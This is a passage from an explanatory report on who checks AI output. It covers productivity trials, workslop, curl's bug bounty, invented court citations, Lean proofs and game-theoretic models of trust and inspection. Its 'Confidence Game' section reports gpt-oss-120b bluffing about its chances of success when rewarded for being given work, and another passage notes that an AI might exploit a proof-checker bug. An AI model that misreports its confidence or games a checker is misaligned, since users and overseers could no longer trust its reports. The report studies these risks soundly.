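Such a test could become part of the technical standards that makers will use to show they comply with the Act. The European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025, which is one reason for the delay to the high-risk rules, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. By that month, the standards bodies had published only one of the standards, on how makers manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

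## Who does the checking, and who pays for it?

Rules such as Article 14 can call for effective oversight, but someone still has to take the time to provide it. Most AI output has no appointed overseer. Verification labour is all the human work of checking and correcting AI output, whoever does it. A user can do this work, pass it to a colleague or a stranger, or leave it undone and hope someone else notices any errors.

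How people divide the work of checking AI output matters for oversight because the person who could check it with the least effort often has little to lose from an error. The division also affects how burdensome distrust is. A user who doubts an assistant can check its work or stop using it, but someone who receives other people's AI output can't easily do without it.

### What checking costs the user

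The best-known measurement, now mostly of historical interest, comes from a trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025. It was run by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. The programmers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reproduces the trial's abstract.

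Checking seems to have caused a large part of the slowdown. According to Willison, the programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. A task that took 100 minutes without AI would have taken 119 minutes with it, including about 11 minutes of review. But the programmers thought AI had made them faster, and overestimated its benefit by about 40 percentage points. People's own reports are therefore a poor guide to how much checking they do.

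METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025 (METR, 2026). Ten programmers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without it.

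More recent estimates are higher but less rigorous. In a METR survey from early 2026, the median technical worker reported working three times as fast with AI, though most measures of the value of their work rose by less. METR (2026) also used an AI judge to analyse the transcripts of seven of its own staff, and estimated that AI saved them time by a factor of between 1.5 and 13.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it doesn't show how people would have done without AI. The results were also unusually easy to check, since anyone can time a script.

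All these figures measure only the person who uses the AI. If a programmer finishes in half the time but a colleague then spends an extra hour reviewing the code, the team may not have saved any time. Even the best assistants leave work for someone to do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

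### Passing the work on

*AI Debt* (2026) argues that measuring only the user's time overstates the benefits of AI. Programmers use the term "technical debt" for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. AI debt, by analogy, is the obligation to repair work that someone produced faster than they validated it. This obligation often falls on someone else, such as a judge, teacher, reviewer or colleague, who has to check, correct or reject the work.

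Suppose an employee saves 30 minutes by having an AI assistant write a report and sending it unchecked. Three readers then lose 15 minutes each working out which parts are wrong. If the employee had spent 20 minutes checking the report first, the readers would not have lost that time.

| What the employee does | Employee's time saved | Readers' time saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the report without AI | 0 | 0 | 0 |
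| Uses AI and checks the report | 10 minutes | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Uses AI and sends it unchecked | 30 minutes | −45 minutes | −15 minutes |

The employee is better off not checking, even though checking would be best for the group. When the employee doesn't check, the group's loss grows with the number of readers, because each reader repeats the same work. The group breaks even with two readers and loses seven hours with 30.

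Passing the checking on to someone else can save time. If an expert can check in two minutes what would take a novice an hour, the novice should send the draft and say that it is unchecked. Problems start when the sender doesn't say so and the recipient has to find out.

Researchers at Stanford University and BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers, have tried to measure this burden in offices. They call the AI output that creates it "workslop". *AI Workslop* (de Fine Licht, 2026) defines the term as AI output that "appears adequate but lacks the substance a task requires", and treats it as a moral question about withholding effort. Fortune (2025) reports that 40% of the 1,150 US employees surveyed had received workslop in the past month. Just under half of it passed between colleagues at the same level, while 18% of respondents had received it from people who reported to them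 and 16% from people above them.

In BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop*, 53% of employees admit to sending workslop at least sometimes. Respondents estimate that each case took 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with. BetterUp puts the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000 people with 40% affected.

The $9 million is probably much too high an estimate of the cost AI adds. According to AB magazine, the two hours were only about 20 minutes more than recipients would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. If the $186 covers the full two hours, the extra cost is about a sixth of the $9 million, or $1.5 million. Even this lower figure is uncertain, because the survey relies on recipients to recognise AI-written work and to remember how long they spent dealing with it.

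Distrust can give recipients more checking to do. BetterUp's respondents estimated that 15.4% of the work they received was workslop. If a check takes 15 minutes, a manager who distrusts everything would spend 25 hours on 100 documents to find about 15 bad ones. Careful senders would get no credit for having already checked their work. They could save the manager much of this time by attaching a short note on what they checked and how, if the manager has reason to believe it.

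### The end of curl's bug bounty

The project behind curl, an open-source program for transferring data, used to pay a bounty to people who found security flaws. Its volunteer maintainers received AI-written reports from strangers who, unlike colleagues, would not have to face them again. The maintainers had to examine every report, because ignoring a real flaw could leave curl's users open to attack.

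AI makes it worthwhile to submit reports that are almost certainly wrong. Suppose the bounty is $1,000 and a reporter values an hour at $20. If a report takes five hours to research, it costs the reporter $100 and is worth writing only if the chance of success is above 10%. If an assistant writes it in six minutes, it costs $2 and is worth submitting at any chance above 0.2%. Maintainers who take half an hour to examine each report could then spend up to 250 hours for each real flaw.

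Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, tried several ways to shift the burden back to the reporters. LWN describes a form that required them to declare their use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Bans failed because a banned reporter could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. According to ITPro's *A torrent of AI slop submissions*, seven reports arrived within 16 hours in January 2026. The project ended the bounty that month.

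Rejecting all AI-assisted reports would have been a mistake. Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties* quotes a news report that Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good ones that had led to corrections. Ending the bounty removed the financial incentive to submit careless reports while still allowing useful ones, but it also stopped rewarding careful work and didn't make reports easier to check.

### Invented citations in court

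Courts can punish people who pass on unchecked work. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-invented content, usually citations to nonexistent cases. Willison (2025) noted 116 cases in the database in May 2025. Vaquill (2026) reported 2,184 as of 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States.

This nineteenfold rise doesn't measure how fast the problem has grown, because Charlotin counts only cases that a court has dealt with, and judges and lawyers now know to look for invented citations. The count also includes a few cases where the court did not confirm that anyone had used AI. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford found, in an analysis Willison quotes, that most of the US cases involve people without lawyers. These people often can't afford legal help and may not know how to check a citation.

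Lawyers have less excuse for not checking. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a judge who fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course, but still granted part of his motion. A fine this small is a weak incentive on its own. If one unchecked brief in five contains an invented citation and the court notices half of these, the expected fine is $100 per unchecked brief, whereas two hours of checking at $300 an hour would cost $600. Damage to the lawyer's reputation probably matters more. Charlotin told AFP that a lawyer's credibility is "in tatters" after such a mistake, even if the client wins.

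In court, the opposing side often does the checking. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey, describes an emergency motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that was full of invented citations. The firm's own review missed them, and opposing counsel found them. Opponents have an unusually strong motive to find errors, so courts are better protected than most offices. But the opponent's client pays for the search, and the court loses time and money too, as Judge Linda Kevins of New York pointed out in a ruling that AFP quotes.

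Some courts have responded by requiring whoever files a document to check it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a new rule under which filers must verify that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Frey mentions a federal judge in Texas who makes lawyers certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional research.

These rules put the work where it takes the least effort, since a lawyer can look up a case in a minute or two, and software could do much of this automatically. Lawyers who switch to specialised legal research tools still need to check the output, because such tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library. Confirming that a real case supports the argument is harder than confirming that it exists, so the other side will still have to read it.

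### Why more checkers can mean less checking

In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a clear reason to check the filings. A report sent to ten colleagues may have no such reader, and each colleague may expect another to check it. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described this situation in 1985 as the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose n people receive the same document. If at least one of them checks it, everyone gains b. Each person who checks it loses c, which is less than b. Each person decides whether to check without knowing what the others will do.

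If everyone behaves alike, no one can be certain to check, because the others could then save themselves the trouble. Nor can everyone be certain not to check, because any one of them would gain by stepping in. So each person must skip the check with some probability s that leaves both choices equally good:

- Checking always gives a payoff of b − c.
- Skipping gives b unless all n − 1 others also skip, so its expected payoff is b(1 − sⁿ⁻¹).

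Setting these equal gives sⁿ⁻¹ = c/b, so s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). Nobody checks if all n people skip, which happens with probability:

sⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If a check costs a fifth of what each person gains from it, the results are:

| People | Chance that each one checks | Average number of checks | Chance that nobody checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.6 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.7 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.6 | 17% |
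| 100 | 1.6% | 1.6 | 20% |

A larger group does about as much checking as a small one but spreads it less reliably. Sometimes several people check the same document, and a document goes unchecked more often than in a small group. Naming one person to check each document would be safer and take less work, because every document would be checked once instead of an average of 1.6 times.

Distrust does help here. If people come to believe errors are twice as common, b doubles, and the chance that none of ten people checks falls from 17% to about 8%. But naming a checker would reduce that chance to zero without changing anyone's opinion of the assistant.

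The model leaves out differences between colleagues, and in practice the one who knows the subject best may always volunteer. It also assumes that a single check finds every error. Where checks are unreliable, as they were for silent errors in code, a second checker helps, especially one who looks for different faults. A team might then name two people and give them different things to test.

### Mathematics with a machine checker

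On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting progress on 372 problems. Checking them was voluntary and open to anyone. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. A human referee can spend weeks checking a single paper.

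OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on.

About 45% of the manuscripts came with code in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean made the difference, since a single error led to all three withdrawals and more than half of the manuscripts had no code. The better reason to trust Lean is that it rejects any proof with a wrong step, however convincing the prose. A human checker no longer has to follow the argument line by line, which is usually the slowest part of refereeing.

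The human still has to find out what the computer has checked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives an example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that says "natural numbers" instead of "positive whole numbers" looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

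Lean would accept this as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it may have a valid proof. For instance, if a programmer accidentally required n to be at least 3 and less than 3, no number would qualify, and the theorem would be vacuously true.

OpenAI's release contains real examples of the gap between code and paper. Xena reports that of 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper addresses Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

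Comparing the statements can take a long time. Axiom, an AI company, has produced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, about 5,600 of which contain the essential definitions. At 100 lines an hour, a person would need about 56 hours to read those definitions. That is much faster than reading all the code, but somebody still has to do it. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of some of the most complicated groups. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it, presumably because a statement written down wrongly would probably be false and so could not be proved.

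A checker also has to run the code. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. His own computer ran out of memory, and he could run the proof only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Lean has also had a bug that could have let a false proof through, and an AI might find such a loophole while trying to get its proof accepted. These risks are much smaller than the risk of an error in a proof written in ordinary prose, and other people can repeat the check.

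Even when a theorem is correct, people may have to do more work before they can understand its proof or build on it. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, write that many of the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release differ from the corresponding papers in subtle or significant ways, and that most of the papers are impenetrable. They value formal proofs mainly as something other mathematicians can understand and build on. When the company Math, Inc. produced AI-written code for a theorem about packing spheres, the team already working on the problem found it easier to start again than to clean up the code.

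Lean makes it much easier to find out whether a result is true, but helps much less with understanding what it means. The recipients still do most of the work of understanding, though OpenAI has said that it will fund workshops and conferences to help mathematicians understand major results by AI.

Lean can also help authors check their own work before they pass it on. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their papers in Lean. Authors already know what theorem they meant to prove, so they can compare it with the Lean statement much faster than a stranger could.

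Few other professions have anything like this. Fahn and Li point out that most work in organisations, including strategy and policy analysis, has no formal standard of correctness for a machine to apply. A court could automatically check whether a citation exists, and a programmer can run tests, but these checks cover only some of the possible errors.

### Whether checking keeps the skill it needs

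Frey shares Catalini and colleagues' worry that firms that hire fewer juniors will run short of people who can check AI's work. MIT Sloan quotes Catalini calling this the "missing junior loop".

A shortage of senior reviewers could take years to appear. Suppose a firm has ten and loses one every two years. If it stops training juniors today, it will still have eight senior reviewers after four years and will have saved the cost of training. After ten years it will have five. Replacements take years to train, so the firm can't wait until it notices the shortage to start training again. It could hire from rivals, but that fails if they have also stopped training juniors.

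There is little evidence that this is already happening. Frey cites a large study of customer support in which an assistant raised productivity by about 14%, with much larger gains for novices. The study shows that AI can help beginners do better work, but it doesn't show whether they would later do better without it. The programmers who held tasks back from METR's experiment are getting less practice at working unaided. One compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. But that comparison expresses a dislike of the slower method, and METR did not test whether anyone's skills had declined.

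People can also learn from checking. In a study by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers caught more silent errors after seeing their own results, but experience with AI agents alone didn't seem to help. Perhaps people learn little from approving output if they never find out what they missed.

How much a checker learns may depend on whether they get feedback and have to think about the problem. A junior lawyer who looks up every citation in an AI-written brief will learn how to use a legal database, but not necessarily how to build an argument. One who drafts the argument first, compares it with the assistant's version and goes through the differences with a senior colleague might learn both. This takes more time than approving the brief, and the firm pays for that time now, while many of the benefits may go to the lawyer's later employers and clients.

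## How makers and users adapt to each other

Most of the earlier calculations used a fixed error rate to work out how closely users should check an assistant. But makers decide how much to spend on safety and accuracy, and they have less reason to spend if few users would notice the difference. Users may in turn check more if makers become careless. Whether widespread doubt leads to better assistants depends on how each side responds to the other.

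Game theorists study such questions by looking for an equilibrium, a situation in which nobody could do better by changing only their own behaviour. Finding equilibria shows which arrangements could last if both sides understood their own interests. People don't always reach an equilibrium, and it may not be good for anyone if they do.

### A simple inspection game

In an inspection game, one side is tempted to break a rule and the other can check whether it has. Researchers have applied these games to arms control, tax audits and fare-dodging, and a basic version fits AI products well. A maker can save s by cutting safety, but loses v if a user's check catches it. The user can spend k on a check, and avoids harm h if the product is unsafe. In this version, checks always work, v is larger than s, and h is larger than k.

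Neither side can settle into a fixed habit. If users always checked, makers would never cut safety, and the checks would be a waste. If users then stopped checking, makers would start to cut safety, which would give users a reason to check again. In equilibrium, each side therefore varies its behaviour, just enough to leave the other side with nothing to gain from either choice. If users check with probability x and makers cut safety with probability y:

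- Cutting safety saves s and costs xv on average, so makers are indifferent when x = s/v.
- Checking costs k and avoids yh on average, so users are indifferent when y = k/h.

With s = 1, v = 5, k = 1 and h = 20, users check 20% of the time and makers cut safety 5% of the time. These rates can arise without anyone choosing at random. For example, the one user in five who finds checking slightly easier might always check.

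For a check that finds every error, k/h is the break-even error rate from the earlier model of when checking is worthwhile. Unlike in that model, makers now respond to users. They cut safety until the rate of unsafe products reaches the break-even point, which leaves users only just willing to check.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other side's costs and benefits, not on its own. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, calls this the "strategic incentive effect". It has odd consequences for policy:

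| | Users check | Makers cut safety | Unsafe and unchecked | Average loss per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 20% | 5% | 4% | 1 |
| Penalty doubled to 10 | 10% | 5% | 4.5% | 1 |
| Cost of a check halved to 0.5 | 20% | 2.5% | 2% | 0.5 |

Doubling the penalty halves how often users check but leaves the share of unsafe products unchanged, because half as many checks are now enough to deter makers. Slightly more unsafe products therefore get through unchecked. Halving the cost of a check halves the share of unsafe products, even though users check no more than before. Someone who measured only how often users checked would wrongly conclude that the lower cost had no effect.

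The effect of distrust depends on what users are wrong about. If they overestimate how often makers cut safety, they will check more than 20% of the time, and makers will stop cutting. Users will then keep finding nothing wrong, and if they learn from this, they will check less again. If they overestimate the harm, believing it to be 40 rather than 20, makers will cut safety only 2.5% of the time. This mistake could last longer because users seldom experience the harm and so have few chances to correct their estimate.

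*Machine Learning Model Trading with Verification under Information Asymmetry* (2026) describes the same structure in the sale of AI models, where a buyer can pay to verify a model before accepting it. The seller would always deceive a buyer who never verified. If verification is cheap and effective enough, the only equilibrium is again one in which both sides vary their behaviour.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to training, where one AI system solves problems and another audits the answers. It adds a penalty for auditing an answer that turns out to be sound. In the notation above, if checking a safe product carries an extra penalty f, makers cut safety with probability (k + f)/(h + f). Raising f from 0 to 4 increases the unsafe share from 5% to 21%. An office where people resent having good work questioned could therefore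 end up with much worse work.

They also point out that the two sides may never settle at the equilibrium, because each keeps reacting to the other. They address this by continually adjusting both systems' rewards during training, which reduced false answers on programming problems by up to 52% in a small language model. Regulators can't adjust the incentives of companies and the public nearly as freely.

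### People respond to penalties anyway

In *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, Rauhut and Junker (2009) tested the prediction that bigger penalties don't improve behaviour. They ran an experiment with 196 people in a laboratory in Leipzig. Half of them could steal points from one another, and each potential thief had an inspector who could pay to check whether they had stolen. A thief gained 5 points from a theft, and the penalty for getting caught was 6 points in one half of the session and 25 in the other. Inspectors paid 5 points for each inspection and received 10 if they found a theft.

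In equilibrium, people would steal half the time whatever the penalty, while the higher penalty would cut inspections from 83% to 20%. Inspections actually fell by less than this. Theft fell too, and the penalty had a stronger effect on theft than on inspections. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment works because people do not reason as strategically as the theory assumes.

Each penalty applied for only 15 rounds, and participants saw only the decisions of the people they had just played with, so they may not have had time to reach the equilibrium. An AI company with lawyers and economists might also be more strategic than the people in the experiment. But the theory also requires users to check less when they learn that the penalty has gone up, and most users of an assistant probably don't know what the penalty is. Penalties may therefore work better than the simple game suggests,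 though makers would still have reason to cut safety if users came to rely on the law instead of checking.

### Trust as checking less

Users in the simple game have no memory, but real users return to the same assistant many times and may check it less once it has done well. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as this reduced monitoring, which researchers can measure by counting how often one party checks on the other. Many earlier models treated cooperating with someone as the same thing as trusting them, so researchers could not use them to ask whether trust leads to cooperation.

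The trusting player in the model checks its partner every round at first. Once the partner has cooperated often enough, the player keeps cooperating and checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a betrayal, the player goes back to checking every round and copying the partner's last move. An exploiter cooperates until the other player trusts it, then starts betraying. The exploiter has about a 24% chance of betraying five times in a row undetected if the trusting player checks a quarter of the time, and about an 82% chance if the player checks 4% of the time.

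Trusting players remained common even when exploiters were present, because they saved so much by checking less. They also coped better with honest mistakes, because overlooking many of them prevented a cycle of retaliation. But where the temptation to betray was strongest, checking 4% of the time instead of 25% led to less cooperation.

This definition makes trust easy to measure, but it assumes that people who trust an assistant more check it less, and Pyae's survey found little sign of that. Someone who always checks out of habit would count as distrustful however much they liked the assistant, and a user who never checks would count as trusting even if they disliked it.

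### Trust or check?

Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, apply the idea to users and makers of AI. Makers either pay extra to build safe systems or build unsafe ones. Users follow one of five strategies over a series of rounds:

- Always adopt: use the system every round and never check.
- Never adopt: avoid the system altogether.
- Tit-for-tat: use it in the first round, check every round, and continue only if the maker was safe the last time.
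- Trusting: play tit-for-tat until the maker has been safe several times in a row, then keep using the system and check only occasionally.
- Distrusting: play tit-for-tat until the maker has been unsafe several times in a row, then avoid the system and check only occasionally.

The trusting and distrusting users both end up checking less, so even in this model a low rate of checking can indicate either trust or distrust.

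The table gives average payoffs per round, calculated from the paper's formulas and typical values. A safe system is worth 4 to the user and an unsafe one −0.8. The maker gains 4 from each round of use, making the system safe reduces the maker's payoff by 0.5, and the penalty for an unsafe system is 0.1. Each check reduces the user's payoff by 0.5. The last two kinds of user change their behaviour after three of the ten rounds, then check a quarter of the time.

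| User's strategy | User, safe maker | User, unsafe maker | Safe maker | Unsafe maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always adopt | 4.00 | −0.80 | 3.50 | 3.90 |
| Never adopt | 0 | 0 | −0.50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 3.50 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Trusting | 3.76 | −0.58 | 3.50 | 0.39 |
| Distrusting | 3.50 | −0.32 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

In the model, an unsafe maker profits from users who never check but loses the others after one round. If everyone is willing to try the system, safe makers earn more than unsafe ones as long as at least 12% of users check. These checkers protect everyone else, but they benefit less from a safe system than users who never check. Users tend to copy whoever is doing better, so when makers are safe, the checkers gradually disappear. Of the three kinds of checker, trusting users last longest because they spend less than half as much on checking as the other two.

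Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes that can last:

| Long-run outcome | When it is stable |
|---|---|
| Nobody adopts, and makers are unsafe | Unsafe systems do users more harm than good |
| Everyone adopts, and makers are unsafe | Unsafe systems are still better than nothing, and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety |
| Everyone adopts, and makers are safe | The penalty is larger than the cost of safety |

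Only the third outcome is desirable. But if unsafe systems are harmful, the first is stable however large the penalty is. A maker with no customers gains nothing by paying for safety, and it never pays the penalty because nobody uses its product. Users have no reason to adopt an unsafe product. The same penalty can therefore support either outcome, depending on where the market starts, so a penalty that would have preserved people's trust may not restore it once it is lost.

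Penalties have a much larger effect here than in the simple game because of an assumption about who catches unsafe makers. In the simple game, an unsafe maker pays the penalty only if a user checks. In Bashir and colleagues' payoffs, it pays whenever people use its product, even if none of them ever checks, as if a regulator always found out. This is why makers can stay safe in a world where nobody checks. If the penalty depended on users' checks, an unsafe maker would earn 4 from users who never check and a safe maker would earn 3.5, so that world could not last, however large the penalty.

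A real regulator would be somewhere in between. If it caught one unsafe maker in ten, the penalty would have to be more than 5 to outweigh a safety cost of 0.5. So the paper's advice that penalties should exceed the cost of safety is sound only if "penalty" means the average amount an unsafe maker pays, caught or not.

### What happens when penalties are weak

Bashir and colleagues simulated very large populations that started with an equal mix of strategies. With the penalty at 0.1 and the cost of safety at 0.5, the outcome depended on the cost of checking. When that cost was low, the distrusting strategy became the most common and makers became safe. Of the results from these models, this one most clearly supports the view that distrust strengthens oversight. However, users who never check still do slightly better when makers are safe, so they should slowly spread, and the safety may not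 last.

When each check lowered a user's payoff by 0.5, the population cycled. Users stopped checking once makers were safe, makers then became unsafe, and more vigilant users took over until makers improved again. Nobody in the simulation overreacts to errors or fails to notice them, so if trust in AI does swing back and forth, which researchers have yet to show, people's biases may not be the only cause.

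When checking had a high cost of 1, most users at first relied on the product too much, adopting it without checking. Makers took advantage by becoming unsafe. Users then gave up on the product, which left them relying on it too little, and the market stayed in the first outcome.

Bashir and colleagues also ran simulations in which 100 users and 100 makers learned by trial and error instead of copying others. Makers stayed safe at higher checking costs than in the main model, because enough trusting users remained to catch unsafe makers. When a check cost 2, adoption collapsed if users and makers picked a strategy at random 1% of the time, but 56% of makers remained safe if both groups did so 10% of the time. It seems to help if users don't all behave alike, since a few of them will then always be checking.

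### When an assistant reports its own confidence

In Bashir and colleagues' model, distrusting users can check on a maker without using its product. In practice, users can sometimes do this, for example by reading an audit, but often they can only find out whether an assistant can do a task by giving it the task. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study this second case in *The Confidence Game*. In their model, an assistant tells the user whether its chance of success on a task is high or low. The user then either pays a fee to delegate the task or does it herself, which takes more effort but always works.

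Suppose success is worth 10 to a user, doing the task herself takes effort she values at 4, and the assistant's fee is 1. If the assistant succeeds with probability p, delegating is worth 10p − 1 on average, while doing it herself is worth 6. She should delegate if p is above 0.7. In general, the threshold is 1 − (e − c)/r, where e is the effort, c is the fee and r is the value of success.

The assistant earns the fee whether or not it succeeds. Some assistants in the model are honest. Others are strategic, meaning they report whatever will earn them the most in fees. Assistants also differ in ability, and the user doesn't know whether hers is honest or how able it is.

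For example, suppose an assistant has a 90% chance of success on the 60% of tasks it finds easy and a 20% chance on the rest. A strategic assistant with nothing to lose will always claim high confidence. If the user thinks there is a 50% chance that her assistant is honest, a confident claim means a 72.5% chance of success, and she should delegate. If she thinks there is only a 20% chance, the same claim means a 66% chance of success, and she should do the task herself. The dividing line is a 40% chance that the assistant is honest.

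Arghal and colleagues describe four trust regions for the last task in a series:

- Distrust: the user delegates nothing, whatever the assistant reports. In the example, this is everything below 40%.
- Boundary: at exactly 40%, she is indifferent after a confident report and might do either.
- Conditional trust: above 40%, she delegates if the assistant reports high confidence.
- Blind trust: within the region of conditional trust, if she thinks the assistant very able but doubts its honesty, she may delegate even after a report of low confidence. The task is probably easy whatever the assistant reports.

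### Why honest reporting breaks down

Honest reporting is never an equilibrium in the two-task game that Arghal and colleagues solve. On the last task, the assistant has no future business to protect by being honest. On the first task, a user who believed that every report was honest would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. A strategic assistant could therefore bluff on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation.

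An assistant always bluffs if its reputation would survive a failure. If one failure would end the user's trust and the assistant values the next fee enough, it bluffs only some of the time. In the simplest version of this second case, it bluffs more when the user trusts it more. Some suspicion can therefore make the assistant's reports more honest, but with too much, the user no longer acts on them.

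Distrust can also last after the reason for it is gone. A user who doesn't delegate never sees whether the assistant would have succeeded. In the example, a user who puts the chance of honesty at 30% does every task herself, so she might never find out if the maker replaced the assistant with an honest one. Too much trust is easier to correct, because a user who delegates will see at least some of the failures.

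The user still sees the assistants' confidence reports. If strategic assistants always claim high confidence, one that reports low confidence must be honest, and she should trust it next time. But strategic assistants could learn to report low confidence on one task to gain her trust on the next. When the user doubts that most assistants are honest, the game has equilibria in which strategic assistants understate their chances of success on easy tasks.

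The prediction that distrust will persist also depends on the assumption that the user thinks only about the current task. If the assistant has a 20% chance of being honest, delegating after a confident report would leave her about 0.4 worse off on average than doing the work herself. But an honest assistant would leave her 2 better off on every task it was confident about, so someone with hundreds of tasks ahead should try it. Ten results would give her a fair idea of whether it was honest, since an honest assistant would get about nine right and a bluffer about six. Distrust is more likely to persist among people who rarely need help, or for whom a single failure would do serious harm.

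### A language model in the assistant's place

Arghal and colleagues then gave the assistant's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight language model that OpenAI released in 2025. They told it whether its chance of success was 85% or 15% and asked which of the two it would report. They repeated this about 4,000 times, varying the user's beliefs and the importance of the first fee relative to the second. They calculated the user's behavior instead of having a person play the role.

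When the researchers told the model that it would probably fail a task, it claimed high confidence 56% of the time. It almost never understated its chances on easy tasks. Where the theory predicted that it would always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time, apparently because it underestimated how readily the user would delegate and how well its reputation would survive a failure.

The prompt described the model as strategic, allowed its report to differ from the truth, and instructed it to maximise its payoff, so the experiment is not evidence that assistants bluff of their own accord. It shows what a model may do when it is rewarded for being given work, whether or not the work succeeds. Training on users' approval might create a similar incentive without anyone intending it.

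On real mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right, the game made its confidence less informative. When it reported at least 90% confidence, it was right 87% of the time if the researchers simply asked the question, but only 74% in the game. The gap between its average confidence on right and wrong answers also halved.

Arghal and colleagues calculated how much users would lose from the bluffing in the first experiment. A user who believed every report would lose 68% of what she could have gained by delegating to an honest assistant. A sophisticated user, who knew exactly how often the assistant bluffed, would still suffer 71% of that loss, because the reports no longer contained the information she needed to avoid it. Out of a possible gain of 100, the trusting user would get about 32 and the sophisticated one about 52.

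Rational discounting therefore helps, but users still can't tell which of two identical reports is the bluff. And when all the assistants were strategic and more than 73% of them were able, users who knew about the bluffing but misjudged how many assistants were able did worse on average than users who believed every report, because their scepticism made them miss out on help that was worth having.

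About two-thirds of the 68% loss comes from the second task, where Arghal and colleagues assumed, without measuring, that the model would always bluff. The loss rose to as much as 85% when they worded the prompt differently.

### How far the models apply

In Bashir and colleagues' main model, users copy people who are doing better. In practice, someone who accepts a colleague's unchecked AI report may not learn for months, if ever, that it was wrong. Undetected errors make people who don't check look more successful than they are, so copying could spread the habit faster than the model predicts. In the trial-and-error version, users don't copy each other, but they still learn the full payoff of each choice immediately.

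Two tasks also give a user little evidence of how reliable an assistant is. A user with a record of 100 confident answers, 74 of them right, would know to treat the next confident answer as 74% likely to be right. An assistant that expected her to keep such a record would have more to lose by bluffing. But the record would give her only an average, and it would be out of date as soon as the maker released a new version.

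Neither model lets users choose between rival makers. In the simple game, the threat of losing customers to a rival works like a larger penalty, so on its own it would reduce checking without improving safety. Rivals might help more by making checks easier, since a user can put the same question to two assistants and look closely only where they disagree. Users would also have to judge each assistant separately, because some cheat far more often than others. If people blame "AI" in general for one maker's failure, careful makers lose business too and have less reason to be careful.

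A product usually has many users, which the simple game also leaves out. Suppose 100 people use the same product, a check by any one of them exposes an unsafe maker to the penalty of 5, and each check protects only the user who does it. Makers are indifferent between cutting safety and not when the chance that somebody checks is 20%, which requires each user to check only about 0.2% of the time. Makers still cut safety 5% of the time, but almost nobody is protected when they do. If one user's discovery would warn all the others, each would have even less reason to check, just as colleagues leave checking a shared document to one another.

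### What independent evaluation would change

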